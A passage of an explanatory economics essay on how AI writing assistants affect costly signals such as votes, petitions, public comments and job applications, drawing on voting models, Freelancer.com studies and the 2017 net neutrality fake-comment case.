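The first ratio on the right weights numbers by intensity, as the letters did. The second reflects what Krishna and Morgan describe as an underdog effect, in which an extra vote is more likely to matter for the side that is behind. If B is expected to lead, A is more likely to be one vote behind than one vote ahead. An extra vote for A would force a tie in the first case, and an extra vote for B would force one in the second.

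The underdog effect narrows the margin because it gives supporters of the trailing side more reason to vote, but it can't reverse the result. Suppose A would produce the larger total benefit but were expected to receive fewer votes. A would then be the underdog, so both ratios on the right would be greater than 1, and A would have to receive more votes than B, which contradicts the assumption.

The gap in turnout can be much smaller than the gap in intensity. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, B's supporters care four times as much as A's, and voters don't know how many people are on each side. In a large electorate, B's supporters vote at only twice the rate of A's. Somebody who inferred intensity directly from turnout would correctly identify the side that cared more but underestimate how much more it cared.

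The result doesn't require costs to be spread evenly across the whole population. In a large election, P is so small that only people with costs very close to zero vote, and most smooth distributions are roughly even over such a narrow range. The number of people who vote also grows with the electorate, so luck matters less. Krishna and Morgan prove that the probability that majority rule selects the utilitarian choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows. A candidate favoured by only 10 per cent of people will therefore almost certainly win a large enough election if those people care more than nine times as much as the other 90 per cent.

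The 2012 draft assumes that costs are unrelated to preferences and that some people have costs arbitrarily close to zero. The published version, Krishna and Morgan's *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (2015), allows much more uncertainty about the size of the electorate. It gives conditions on the distributions of intensities, costs and electorate sizes that guarantee the result, and shows that without them, elections can produce a choice that isn't utilitarian.

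This could happen if very few people have low costs, so that the share of people with a cost below c grows with the square of c. Someone who cares three times as much is then nine times as likely to vote, provided one vote is equally likely to change the result on either side. If 80 per cent of people would gain 1 unit from A and 20 per cent would gain 3 units from B, A has the larger total benefit, by 80 to 60. But B gets more votes, because this pattern of costs gives intensity too much weight.

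The voting rule matters as well. If a developer changed its model's behaviour only when two-thirds of the votes favoured the change, opponents would have four times their usual weight by Krishna and Morgan's calculation, not twice as the developer might expect. The threshold doubles their weight directly, and each of their votes is also about twice as likely to be decisive. For example, the change passes at 5 votes to 2 and fails at 5 to 3, so one opponent can turn a clear loss into a clear win, whereas one supporter can only create or break a tie (exactly two-thirds in favour).

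Faravelli and Man (2020), in *Generalized majority rules*, qualify this. When the level of support for each option is known in advance, a range of other thresholds does as well as simple majority in the limit. If the population is large enough, choosing the option that most people are expected to support, without holding an election, is also better than either. Costly voting is therefore most useful when the decision-maker doesn't already know how much support each option has.

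### What happens as voting gets cheaper

Krishna and Morgan give an example with an electorate of about 100 people. Two-thirds favour A and would gain 1/3 of a unit each if A won. The other third favour B and would gain 1 unit each if B won. The cost of voting is spread evenly across people from 0 to 1/3 of a unit. The total gain would be about 22 units if A won and 33 if B won, so B is the utilitarian choice.

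Solving the equations for this example shows that about 10 per cent of A's supporters and 25 per cent of B's vote. On average, A gets roughly 6 votes and B gets 8, and B wins about 70 per cent of the time. With a million people in the same proportions, B would win more than 99 per cent of the time. If voting costs nothing, everyone votes and A wins by two to one.

The switch from B to A begins only when almost all of B's supporters are voting. Until then, if everybody's cost falls by the same proportion, turnout on both sides rises by the same factor, so the ratio between them stays the same. B's supporters reach near-full turnout first because they care more and already vote at a higher rate. After that, any further fall in costs can only bring out more of A's supporters.

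| Highest cost | A's supporters who vote | B's supporters who vote | Average votes, A to B | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 25% | 6 to 8 | 70% |
| 1/24 | 32% | 83% | 21 to 28 | 83% |
| 1/300 | 75% | 100% | 50 to 33 | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 67 to 33 | under 1% |

Cutting the effort of voting to an eighth improves the decision, because B's lead is less likely to disappear by chance when more people vote. So if a developer receives three times as many letters after AI assistants arrive, this alone doesn't show that the letters have stopped reflecting how strongly people feel. It would be more worrying if nearly everyone on one side were already writing.

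However, AI assistants are unlikely to reduce everyone's costs by the same proportion. Some people will have an assistant that acts for them without being asked, while others will still write their own letters. In the electorate of a million, for example, only about 460 people vote at the original costs. Suppose 1 per cent of the million can now vote with no effort, and they have the same mix of preferences as everybody else. All 10,000 of them vote, which gives A about 6,700 votes and B about 3,300. One more vote then has practically no chance of changing the result, so nobody else votes and A wins.

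Kaplow and Kominers (2020), in *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, point out that models like Krishna and Morgan's assume that no group of voters has a cost of exactly zero. That simplification was reasonable when voting meant a trip to a polling station, but it doesn't fit an online consultation in which software can respond on people's behalf.

The effort people spend on taking part is itself a loss, so higher costs are not always better. In the example of the 100 people, refusing to answer is 194 units better than answering. If each of the 49 objectors spent 2 units of effort on a letter, they would use up 98 of those units. Chakravarty, Kaplan and Myles (2010), in *The Benefits of Costly Voting*, find that a voting cost can still raise overall welfare when enough people care very little but the average intensity is high.

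### Petitions and protests

Unlike an election, a petition has no fixed rule for turning signatures into a result, so its effect depends on what a decision-maker concludes from their number. The cost of signing therefore has to make the signatures credible as well as keep indifferent people from signing.

In Hill's three-voter model, the cost of acting makes claims of intensity credible. Before two candidates choose their policies, each voter can take a costly action, such as volunteering or donating. The candidates know which policy each voter prefers but not how much she cares. Suppose each voter has a one in four chance of caring intensely, and getting her preferred policy is worth 6 units to an intense voter and 1 to a mild one. The candidates will side with the voter in the minority only if she acts and neither of the other two does.

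A mild third voter may be tempted to act as though she were intense. This would work if both others were mild, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. Since winning is worth 1 unit to her, the action must cost at least 0.56 units to deter her.

Acting must not cost too much either. An intense member of the majority who stays silent loses if her ally is mild and the third voter is intense. This has a probability of 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, and losing would leave her 6 units worse off, so she will act only if acting costs no more than about 1.13 units. Acting therefore distinguishes intense from mild voters on both sides only if it costs between 0.56 and 1.13 units.

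In Hill's model, candidates suddenly lose information about intensity once the only available action costs less than a threshold, because mild voters then imitate intense ones. The candidates have to rely on their prior beliefs, and they side with the majority. But voters in the model can choose how much cost to bear, so intense voters can move to a costlier action when a less costly one no longer sets them apart. An objector whose letter no longer stands out might travel to a public hearing instead. Hill suggests that people sometimes repeat implausible claims or stand by a disreputable candidate because the cost of doing so shows how strongly they feel.

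This hurts the majority in two ways, since its intense members have to act and it sometimes loses anyway. Hill finds that when costly action separates intense voters from mild ones, it raises total welfare only if the intense voters care more than five times as much. The model is also harder to apply to large groups, where each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. Hill keeps the result by assuming that candidates regard a group as intense only if every member acts. That assumption might hold for a small village threatened by a new road, but it is hard to believe for a national petition.

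In other models, turnout is evidence of what people know. In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993), a political leader tries to learn from the size of a protest whether a policy should change. For example, a petition might ask a regulator to withdraw a health chatbot. People who have always opposed chatbots would sign whatever advice they received, and people who barely care wouldn't sign even if the advice was bad. The useful signatures come from moderates who care enough to sign, but only if the chatbot gave them bad advice. The leader in Lohmann's model therefore subtracts the expected number of extremists from the turnout and changes the policy if the remainder is above a threshold.

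Lowering the cost of signing would have two opposite effects in such a model. Some people who used to stay silent would sign if the chatbot had harmed them, which would give the regulator new information. But some moderates who used to sign only after a bad experience would sign regardless. The regulator would have to discount a larger share of the signatures and would find it harder to estimate that share.

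*Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) shows which effect dominates as costs approach zero. Their theory covers what they call informal elections, such as protests, petitions and polls, where a policymaker sees the total turnout but can't tell why each person took part. Participants all want the policy that suits the facts, but they may need more or less evidence than the policymaker does.

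Suppose the regulator will withdraw the chatbot only if it is 90 per cent sure that the chatbot is harmful, while users want it withdrawn whenever harm is more likely than not. Each user has had a good or a bad experience, and 70 per cent of experiences point to the truth. A signature for withdrawal matters only when the count of signatures puts the regulator at its threshold, where the odds of harm are 9 to 1. A user with a good experience should lower those odds to 9 × 30/70, or about 3.9 to 1. Harm is still more likely than not, so she signs if signing takes no effort. Users with bad experiences sign too, so the regulator learns almost nothing from the count.

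If 95 per cent of experiences pointed to the truth, the same user's odds would be 9 × 5/95, or about 0.5 to 1, so she would not sign. Only noise in the count would then limit how informative an effortless petition could be. Effortless participation can therefore work very well, but only when people's own evidence is strong compared with their disagreement with the decision-maker about how much proof is needed.

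In the 70 per cent case, a cost makes the petition informative again. Both kinds of user want the chatbot withdrawn, but those with bad experiences want it more, so some levels of effort are worthwhile only for them. Ekmekci and Lauermann note that higher stakes have the same effect as lower costs, since people weigh the stakes against the cost. Citizens who are too eager therefore lose credibility, because the policymaker expects them to take part whatever they have seen.

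Fake participants do a different kind of damage by adding noise to the turnout. Ekmekci and Lauermann measure how informative a protest is by taking the difference in expected turnout between when the policy is needed and when it isn't, then dividing by the standard deviation of the noise. If a petition would get 1,000 more signatures when the policy is needed, and the standard deviation is 500, the informativeness is 2. If automated signatures raise the standard deviation to 5,000, the informativeness falls to 0.2. The policymaker then responds less to the count, which gives genuine participants less reason to sign. Past a certain point, a small increase in noise can end all informative participation.

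The number of people who turn up for the other side may not help much. Ekmekci and Lauermann find that usually only one side protests when taking part is costly for everybody. They give the example of airport and highway construction, which attracts large protests against it but rarely any in favour. An AI developer that receives only complaints about a rule shouldn't conclude that nobody likes the rule.

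### Duty and extremism

The participation rule assumes that people take part to change the result, which is hard to reconcile with large elections. Kaplow and Kominers cite an estimate that one vote had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election. Under the rule, someone who gives up $5 worth of time to vote should do so only if her candidate's victory is worth at least $300 million to her. For a seat in a state legislature, where the chance is about 1 in 15,000, the victory would still have to be worth at least $75,000.

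Most voters must therefore have another reason to vote, such as a sense of duty or the pleasure of taking part. If D is the value of voting for its own sake, a person votes when v × P + D > c. Once D exceeds c for many people, P becomes so small that intensity hardly affects who votes. Kaplow and Kominers show that if D and c are also unrelated to preferences, voters are representative of the whole population. The result is then the same as if everyone had voted, however low the turnout.

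Intensity can still matter if people who care more also feel a stronger duty to vote. But they could instead be less likely to vote. If people enjoy voting for candidates who resemble them, those with extreme views may stay at home when both candidates are moderates, and they may be the ones who care most.

*Altruism and Voting* instead attributes high turnout to voters' concern for how the result affects other people. If a voter thinks her candidate's victory is worth $10 to each of 300 million people, she would value it at $3 billion in total. Even a 1 in 60 million chance of bringing it about is worth $50, which easily covers the trip to the polling station. Her decision to vote would then depend mostly on how much she thinks the country would gain, and only slightly on her own stake.

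Making participation easier can also reduce D. Kaplow and Kominers discuss research on postal voting, which saves people a trip but stops their neighbours from seeing them vote. The two changes may leave total turnout about the same while altering who votes. An AI-written letter could have a similar effect if people feel less proud of sending it.

These objections seem less damaging for public consultations than for national elections. When a local hearing usually attracts 30 letters, each writer has a realistic chance of affecting the outcome, and few people see commenting on a draft rule as a civic duty. The participation rule probably describes such small consultations best.

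Whether extremists are a problem depends on what the decision-maker wants to learn. In Krishna and Morgan's theorem, an extremist's gains count in full because she cares more. In Lohmann's model, the leader discounts extremists because their participation reveals nothing about the facts. A developer could reasonably do both by giving weight to the fears of a committed opponent of chatbots without treating her signature as evidence that a particular chatbot gives bad advice.

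### Unequal costs

Differences in money, free time and organisation are a more serious problem for consultations, because whether people take part depends on their costs as well as the intensity of their preferences. Suppose again that a letter has a one in ten chance of changing the decision. A nurse with two jobs would lose 5 units if the model answered questions about private individuals, but writing would cost her 1 unit. Her expected gain from writing is half a unit, so she doesn't write. A retired man would gain 1 unit if the model answered, and writing would cost him 0.05 units. His expected gain is 0.1 units, so he writes, although he cares a fifth as much as she does.

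If costs like these vary at random, they affect both sides equally and largely cancel out. But one side may have more free time, or an organisation that drafts letters and hires buses. Kaplow and Kominers prove that if preferences, costs and duty can be related in any way, any population can produce any mix of preferences among those who turn out. The count alone can't show whether one side cares more or finds it easier to take part.

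A decision-maker who knows what resources the participants have can partly correct for this. Gause (2022), in *Revealing Issue Salience via Costly Protest*, argues that the same protest is stronger evidence of concern when it comes from people with fewer resources. Groups with little money or time will protest only when an issue matters a great deal to them, while well-funded groups can protest about almost anything.

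For example, suppose a fifth of poor groups and a fifth of rich groups care intensely about an issue. All of these groups protest, as do half of the other rich groups but none of the other poor ones. Every protest by a poor group then reflects intense concern, compared with only a third of the protests by rich groups. Gause finds that US legislators behave roughly as this argument predicts. They are more likely to support the preferences of protesters than of people who don't protest, and more likely to support low-income, minority and grassroots protesters than better-resourced ones.

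Letters were becoming weaker evidence of how much people care before AI assistants arrived. According to *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), the leading theories held that legislators should respond to the number of messages because producing so many was costly, but new technology and tactics had already reduced that cost. AI assistants reduce it further and make it more equal across groups. A tenants' group can now send as many polished letters as a trade association, which is fairer, but the letters no longer show that the tenants cared enough to overcome a disadvantage. A march still takes an afternoon and possibly a day's pay, so Gause's argument should apply better to marches than to letters.

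## What happens to a signal when AI makes it cheap

Employers read a carefully written job application much as officials read a long letter, as a sign of something they can't observe directly. Employers are usually looking for ability rather than preference intensity, but researchers have best measured the effects of AI writing in job applications. Economists also first worked out when a signal is believable in that setting.

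### Spence's condition

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. Anyone can claim to be skilled, so the employer needs to see something that only skilled people would find worth doing. Let G be what an applicant gains if the employer takes them for skilled. Let c(skilled) and c(unskilled) be what the signal costs each kind of applicant, counting time and unpleasantness as well as money. The signal separates them when

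c(skilled) < G < c(unskilled)

In Spence's main example, a given level of education costs the less productive group twice as much as the more productive group. If both groups had the same costs, they would choose the same level, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

The example works for cover letters too. Suppose being taken for a skilled programmer is worth $100 to any applicant. Each paragraph tailored to the job takes an unskilled applicant $20 worth of time and a skilled one $10 worth. The employer treats anyone who writes at least n paragraphs as skilled. Unskilled applicants won't write that many if 20n is more than 100, and skilled applicants will if 10n is less than 100, so any standard between 5 and 10 paragraphs separates the skilled from the unskilled.

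| | Cost per paragraph, unskilled | Cost per paragraph, skilled | Standards that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $20 | $10 | 5 to 10 paragraphs |
| AI halves both costs | $10 | $5 | 10 to 20 paragraphs |
| AI equalises the costs | $5 | $5 | None |
| AI removes the costs | $0 | $0 | None |

If AI halves both costs, a standard of six paragraphs stops working, because an unskilled applicant can now meet it for $60. But the employer can ask for twelve paragraphs instead, which only skilled applicants will write. The signal still works as long as the employer notices the change and raises the standard.

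If AI brings everyone's cost down to $5, no required length can distinguish the two kinds of applicant, even though letters still take effort. Both would find it worthwhile to write nineteen paragraphs but not twenty-one. Length also fails to distinguish them if the costs are removed altogether, but letters can then be any length.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, make this point about mental effort in general. If AI makes a task take everyone the same effort, completing it no longer distinguishes people who would have found it hard from those who would have found it easy, though some difference remains if AI only halves each person's effort. AI therefore damages signals of ability by removing the difference in effort. For example, an employer learns nothing about applicants' ability from a letter that takes each of them an hour to write.

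Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that people can also prove something about their minds by doing what only someone with certain knowledge could do. An applicant could once show that she understood the work by spotting a flaw in the job description, but now her AI assistant may have spotted it for her.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best field evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website gave paying members a button that writes proposals for them.

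To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five concerned tailoring, such as whether the freelancer had read the details of the post and understood the goal, and four concerned general qualities, such as grammar and a professional tone. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no credit for it if the freelancer had copied more than 96 per cent of the text from another of their proposals. The scale ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

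The researchers measured effort as the time between a freelancer first opening the job post and submitting the application. This is a rough measure, since people can get distracted with the page open, but they excluded times above 12 minutes. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

Even this small amount of effort was informative. Before ChatGPT, on jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved its chance of winning as much as lowering the price by about $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because the same freelancer wrote more tailored proposals when she spent longer on them, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers placed no clear value on the four general criteria, which a freelancer could satisfy by polishing one proposal and sending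 it to every employer.

Between late March and July 2024, the same improvement in score was worth only about $15. The score no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job with a five-star rating. The time spent on a proposal still did, but employers can't see it. Proposals written with the website's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among those written with the tool, the ones that took longer tended to score lower.

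The proposals' scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but tailoring was no longer evidence of effort.

The two periods in this comparison differed in more than how much effort writing took. AI also changed coding work itself, and the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. The timing does point to AI writing, because employers began giving tailoring less weight soon after ChatGPT's release, and less still once the website had its own tool. But they still gave it some weight and, judging by the $15, seem to have been paying for tailoring after it had stopped predicting good work.

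### A simulated market without signals

These measurements don't show whether employers ended up hiring worse programmers, because nobody can observe ability directly. Galdin and Silbert estimated this with a model of the market before ChatGPT. They assumed, as Spence did, that signalling is easier for more able people, and inferred each freelancer's ability and cost of doing the job from the price and effort the freelancer chose. They then simulated the same market with proposals that carry no information, so that employers could judge freelancers only by price and by visible characteristics such as reputation and country.

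In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Employers couldn't make up for the missing information, mainly because visible characteristics explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability and because able freelancers tended to have somewhat higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers chose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers were about as well off overall, because the lower wages made up for the weaker hires, while freelancers as a group lost about 4 per cent of their gains from the market.

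The 19 and 14 per cent figures come from a simulated market, and nobody has measured such a shift in the real one. The direction of the change is more credible than its exact size, because the simulation removes all the information from proposals, whereas real employers in 2024 still gave tailoring more than half its earlier weight.

### How employers adapted

Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the website's writing tool more closely. They used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from eight months of 2023, and measured tailoring by how many of a job post's distinctive words appeared in the cover letter. They could compare freelancers who gained access to the tool with those who didn't because only some membership plans included it.

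Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The gains were largest for freelancers whose earlier letters had been the least tailored, so the tool narrowed the differences between writers as well as making writing easier for all of them.

After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks (an employer contacting an applicant privately) fell by 52 per cent. The fall began in the first month and was larger among employers who had recently hired people for similar work. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters those were, so freelancers who still did their own tailoring lost much of the reward for it.

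Employers relied more on work histories instead. The correlation between callbacks and the website's reputation score, which summarises a freelancer's past work there, rose by 22 per cent. This is sensible, since a record of completed jobs is much harder to fake than a letter. But it favours established freelancers over newcomers, who could once win work with a good letter.

Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch. This is compatible with most of Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the number of hires barely changed and the main effect was on who got the jobs. Wages also fell in the simulation, but Cui and colleagues did not find this within five months.

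Freelancers submitted most AI-written letters with little or no editing, but the same freelancer was still more likely to get the job when she spent longer revising a draft. An extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average chance for AI-assisted letters. Perhaps employers noticed something in the revised letters that scores for tailoring don't measure.

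### When cheap signals stay informative

A signal can also remain informative but become more wasteful. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which applicants buy AI assistance to demonstrate their ability. Suppose, in the earlier example, that AI reduces the cost of a paragraph from $20 to $5 for unskilled applicants and from $10 to $4 for skilled ones. The employer can still tell them apart, but only by asking for at least 20 paragraphs. A skilled applicant now spends at least $80 on a letter instead of $50, and the employer learns no more than before.

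In one of Vaccari's examples, better AI tools increase the output that skilled people need to show their ability by 17 per cent and the total cost of signalling by 3 per cent. Ability is fully visible with both the old and the new tools, so the extra work reveals nothing more about it.

Whether signals stay informative depends partly on how companies charge for AI. In Vaccari's model, skilled and unskilled people can end up submitting identical work when a tool has a membership fee but costs little to use after that. Unskilled applicants who have paid the fee can improve their letters very cheaply, so a skilled applicant who writes by hand would have to do far more to stand out and may decide it isn't worth it. Freelancer.com's pricing was similar, since members on plans from $8.95 a month could use its tool at no extra charge. The evidence from the website also looks more like this outcome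 than the one in which skilled people write ever longer letters.

In Vaccari's model, an employer can end up knowing less about applicants when it verifies their ability a little more by other means, such as a longer supervised work trial. When signals reveal ability, only skilled applicants buy AI assistance, because the unskilled don't try to compete. A longer trial lets skilled applicants prove more in person and less in writing, so they buy less assistance. The company selling it may then earn more by redesigning and repricing it for unskilled applicants, who use it to match the skilled applicants' letters. The employer can lose more information from the letters than it gains from the trial.

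A long enough trial avoids this problem by separating the applicants without letters. The result also depends on one company being able to set prices. When several companies sell the same tool at cost, signals in the model fully reveal ability.

### From ability to intensity

Someone reading a public comment to gauge how strongly the writer feels wants to know how much she has at stake, and differences in how easily people write make that harder to see. Wojtowicz and DeDeo also describe signals like this, which are equally hard for everyone to send but benefit some senders more than others. The participation rule follows this logic, which reverses one of the results for employers.

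In the example of whether a model should answer questions about private individuals, suppose a strong objector would put up to $100 worth of effort into a letter, and a mild supporter up to $20. Each paragraph takes the objector $40 worth of effort because she is writing in her second language, but it takes the supporter, a lawyer, only $5 worth. She will write at most two paragraphs and he will write up to four, so a developer that judged intensity by length would wrongly conclude that he cares more. If AI reduces her effort to $5 per paragraph as well, she will write up to 20, and any letter with more than four must come from someone who cares a lot.

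When writing takes everyone the same effort, employers can no longer use it to judge ability, but it can help developers judge how strongly people hold their preferences. The finding that AI helped the weakest writers most is therefore bad for employers and potentially good for public consultations. But AI assistants equalise effort mainly by reducing it to almost nothing, and then people who care little can send 20 paragraphs as easily as people who care a lot.

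*Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) gives an example in which recommending any student takes a professor the same effort, but the benefit to the professor differs. The professor gains 10 units if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if it hires a typical one. Writing a glowing letter takes effort worth 4 units for either student. The employer gains 1 unit from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one. Half the students are strong and half are typical.

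At this level of effort, glowing letters already don't reliably identify strong students, which would require each letter to take between 6 and 10 units. The professor writes them for all the strong students and half the typical ones, and the employer acts on two-thirds of them. If the employer acted on more, the professor would gain by praising every typical student. When AI reduces the effort to 1 unit, the employer can prevent this only by acting on one glowing letter in six. A strong student's chance of being hired falls from 67 to 17 per cent. The professor's expected payoff falls from 1.33 to 0.33 units, even though writing has become easier, because the professor can't credibly promise not to use AI.

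If officials responded to public comments in the same way, they would ignore most of them, including those from the people who care most. Experiments on apologies suggest that readers do react this way when they know the writer used AI. An apology resembles a public comment more than a job application does, because it shows how much someone values a relationship. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite research by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher, who found that people rated apologies as less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar made no difference.

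The Freelancer.com evidence also suggests that a signal can be useful even when it takes little effort. A minute and a half of effort was enough to help employers choose, probably because freelancers who apply for many jobs have to ration even their minutes. Officials may likewise have learned more than they realised from small efforts, such as finding the right form and describing one's own situation. No one has measured this for public comments as Galdin and Silbert did for proposals.

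Officials are less able than employers to notice when a signal stops being informative. In Spence's theory, employers hire people, see how well they work and revise their beliefs about what a signal means. Employers on Freelancer.com could do this within weeks, and the experienced ones changed their behaviour most. An official who reads a moving letter about a proposed rule rarely finds out how much the writer cared. She could keep trusting such letters for years after they stopped being informative, or dismiss them all as soon as she heard about AI, and get little evidence that either was a mistake.

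In the simulated job market, employers who hired weaker programmers at least paid lower wages. A developer that misjudges how strongly people object to a rule gets no similar compensation, and most of the harm falls on the people who objected.

Employers could also turn to work histories, but most members of the public have no record of how strongly they felt about earlier rules or whether they were sincere. Organisations often do, and if officials respond as employers did, they will probably give more weight to groups they already know. Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect the loss of costly signals to hurt people without institutional backing most. A national charity that has answered every consultation for 20 years would keep its influence, but a woman who is hiding from her former husband and writes to a developer for the first time would have no record to support her letter.

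## What counts of comments and signatures tell decision-makers

Writing to officials became easy well before AI assistants existed. According to Brookings' *More than spam?*, people who wanted to comment on a proposed US federal rule once had to find it in a printed *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and mail a letter. Now one click on a website is enough, and advocacy groups often supply the text. Research on comments and petitions from before AI assistants shows how much officials could learn from counting them when taking part still required a little effort.

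### Why a comment period is not a vote

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it, consider the relevant comments and explain its final decision. A court can strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer a significant objection.

The number of people who raise an objection has no legal weight. If one engineer shows that a proposed limit on boiler emissions rests on a faulty measurement, the agency has to answer her. If 50,000 people write only that they hate the limit, the agency learns that the limit is unpopular but gets no new facts to address.

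The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells the public that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment is often more useful to it than a thousand form letters. *EPA's Shocking Actions to Gain Support for Its Water Rule*, a hostile commentary in The Daily Signal, quotes this statement against the agency. The criticism is fair, because the EPA's administrator, Gina McCarthy, defended the rule before the Senate in 2015 by saying that about 87 per cent of more than a million comments supported it. Most of those comments were form letters. Officials may have no duty to count comments, but they still cite the count when it favours them.

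### Whether mass comment campaigns change rules

A mass comment campaign is an organised effort that produces many similar submissions to a public body. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues (2019) studied more than 1,000 such campaigns aimed at EPA rules from 2012 onwards. They looked at whether the agency discussed a campaign in its official responses to comments and whether the final rule changed in the way the campaigners wanted.

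The EPA mentioned campaigns in its responses, though less often than other comments. Balla and colleagues found no corresponding effect on the substance of the rules. One reason may be that campaign comments contain little for an agency to use. They average 223 words, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

This doesn't prove the campaigns were useless. A campaign may ask for something the law doesn't allow, or it may defend a proposal that industry is trying to weaken, in which case it succeeds if the proposal stays the same. Groups may also save their campaigns for the rules they expect to lose.

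Environmental groups, rather than businesses, ran most of the campaigns. They ran 411 of the 691 in the centre's table of sponsors, compared with 97 for farming interests and 89 for the energy sector. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, who studied a much larger collection of comments, similarly found that public interest groups mobilise most of them, usually to bring public pressure into a decision that specialists would otherwise settle among themselves.

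Judge-Lord's *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* examines whether this pressure works. He grouped the organisations lobbying on each rule into coalitions and, for a random sample of rules, checked by hand whether each coalition got what it wanted. He also considered whether comments work indirectly, by influencing elected politicians who then press the agency. His *Chapter 5 Conclusion* reports that larger campaigns tend to have the support of more members of Congress, and that coalitions with more support in Congress are more likely to win.

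Both could happen simply because a rule is already in the news, as Judge-Lord acknowledges. But attracting attention is often the purpose of a campaign, so some of the influence is probably real. A member of Congress who sees 30,000 comments from her state learns that an organisation can reach 30,000 people and may contact them again before the next election, though she doesn't learn how strongly each writer feels.

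### The net neutrality docket

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its "net neutrality" rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021, the New York Attorney General reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

About 8.5 million of the comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry funded to support repealing net neutrality rules. The campaign hired marketing firms to collect comments from real people in exchange for rewards such as gift cards. Nearly all of these firms instead used names and addresses they already had and fabricated those people's consent. Another 7.7 million came from a 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality and used software to submit comments under made-up names. Unknown senders submitted a further 1.6 million under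 invented identities, also in favour of net neutrality.

None of this required a language model. The industry campaign spent $4.2 million, about 50 cents a comment, and the student spent almost nothing. AI would mainly have made the fakes harder to spot. The Pew Research Center found that only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived within the same second.

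About 9.3 million of the fake comments supported net neutrality and 8.5 million opposed it, so anyone who counted them would have concluded that the public was split roughly 52 to 48. Ryan Singel of Stanford University set aside the form letters and duplicates, and found that 99.7 per cent of the remaining 800,000 or so comments opposed repeal. A University of Maryland survey that December showed people the arguments on both sides before asking for their view, and 83 per cent opposed repeal.

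Singel's figure is better evidence than the raw count because writing an original comment takes some effort. It shows that the people who cared enough to write in their own words were almost all on one side. But it overstates how one-sided the public was, since most people who mildly favoured repeal had no reason to write. In 2017, a reader could still pick out these comments by their original wording. A language model can now word every fake comment differently, so this method would no longer work.

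The FCC said it relied on the legal and factual arguments in the comments, not on their number, and it repealed the rules by three votes to two.

### How online petitions grow

A petition shows support through the number of people who sign it. The UK government promises to respond officially to petitions on its website that reach 10,000 signatures, and those that reach 100,000 are considered for a debate in Parliament. In *Rapid Rise and Decay in Petition Signing* (2017), Taha Yasseri, Scott Hale and Helen Margetts tracked about 20,000 petitions hour by hour on an earlier version of the site. More than 99 per cent failed to reach 10,000 signatures, and only 0.1 per cent reached 100,000.

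One study modelled the growth of petitions as a process in which existing signatures attract new ones. This effect faded within hours, and a petition's outcome was almost settled after a day or two. A petition's total therefore depends heavily on who happens to see and share it at the start.

A small difference in how well a petition spreads can greatly change how many signatures it gets. In a simplified example, two petitions each begin with 100 signatures. For the first, every 100 signers bring in another 90, who bring in another 81, and so on, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.90), or 1,000. For the second, every 100 signers bring in another 95, for a total of 100 / (1 − 0.95), or 2,000. The second petition gets twice as many signatures because its signers each recruited about 6 per cent more people on average, perhaps thanks to a better photograph.

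Showing people the number of signatures can also change how they sign. In an experiment by Margetts and colleagues (2011), participants could sign petitions and give money to causes after seeing how many others had already signed. This information had the strongest effect when more than a million people had taken part. Hale and colleagues later studied the UK petition site after it began listing its most popular petitions on the front page. The total number of signatures didn't rise, but petitions that were already popular received more of them and the others received fewer.

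If a million people have signed a petition, some of them signed because others already had, so the signatures are not independent reports of what people care about. Someone who fakes the first few thousand signatures may gain genuine ones too, and deleting the fakes later would not remove the genuine signatures they attracted.

### Whether a click shows commitment

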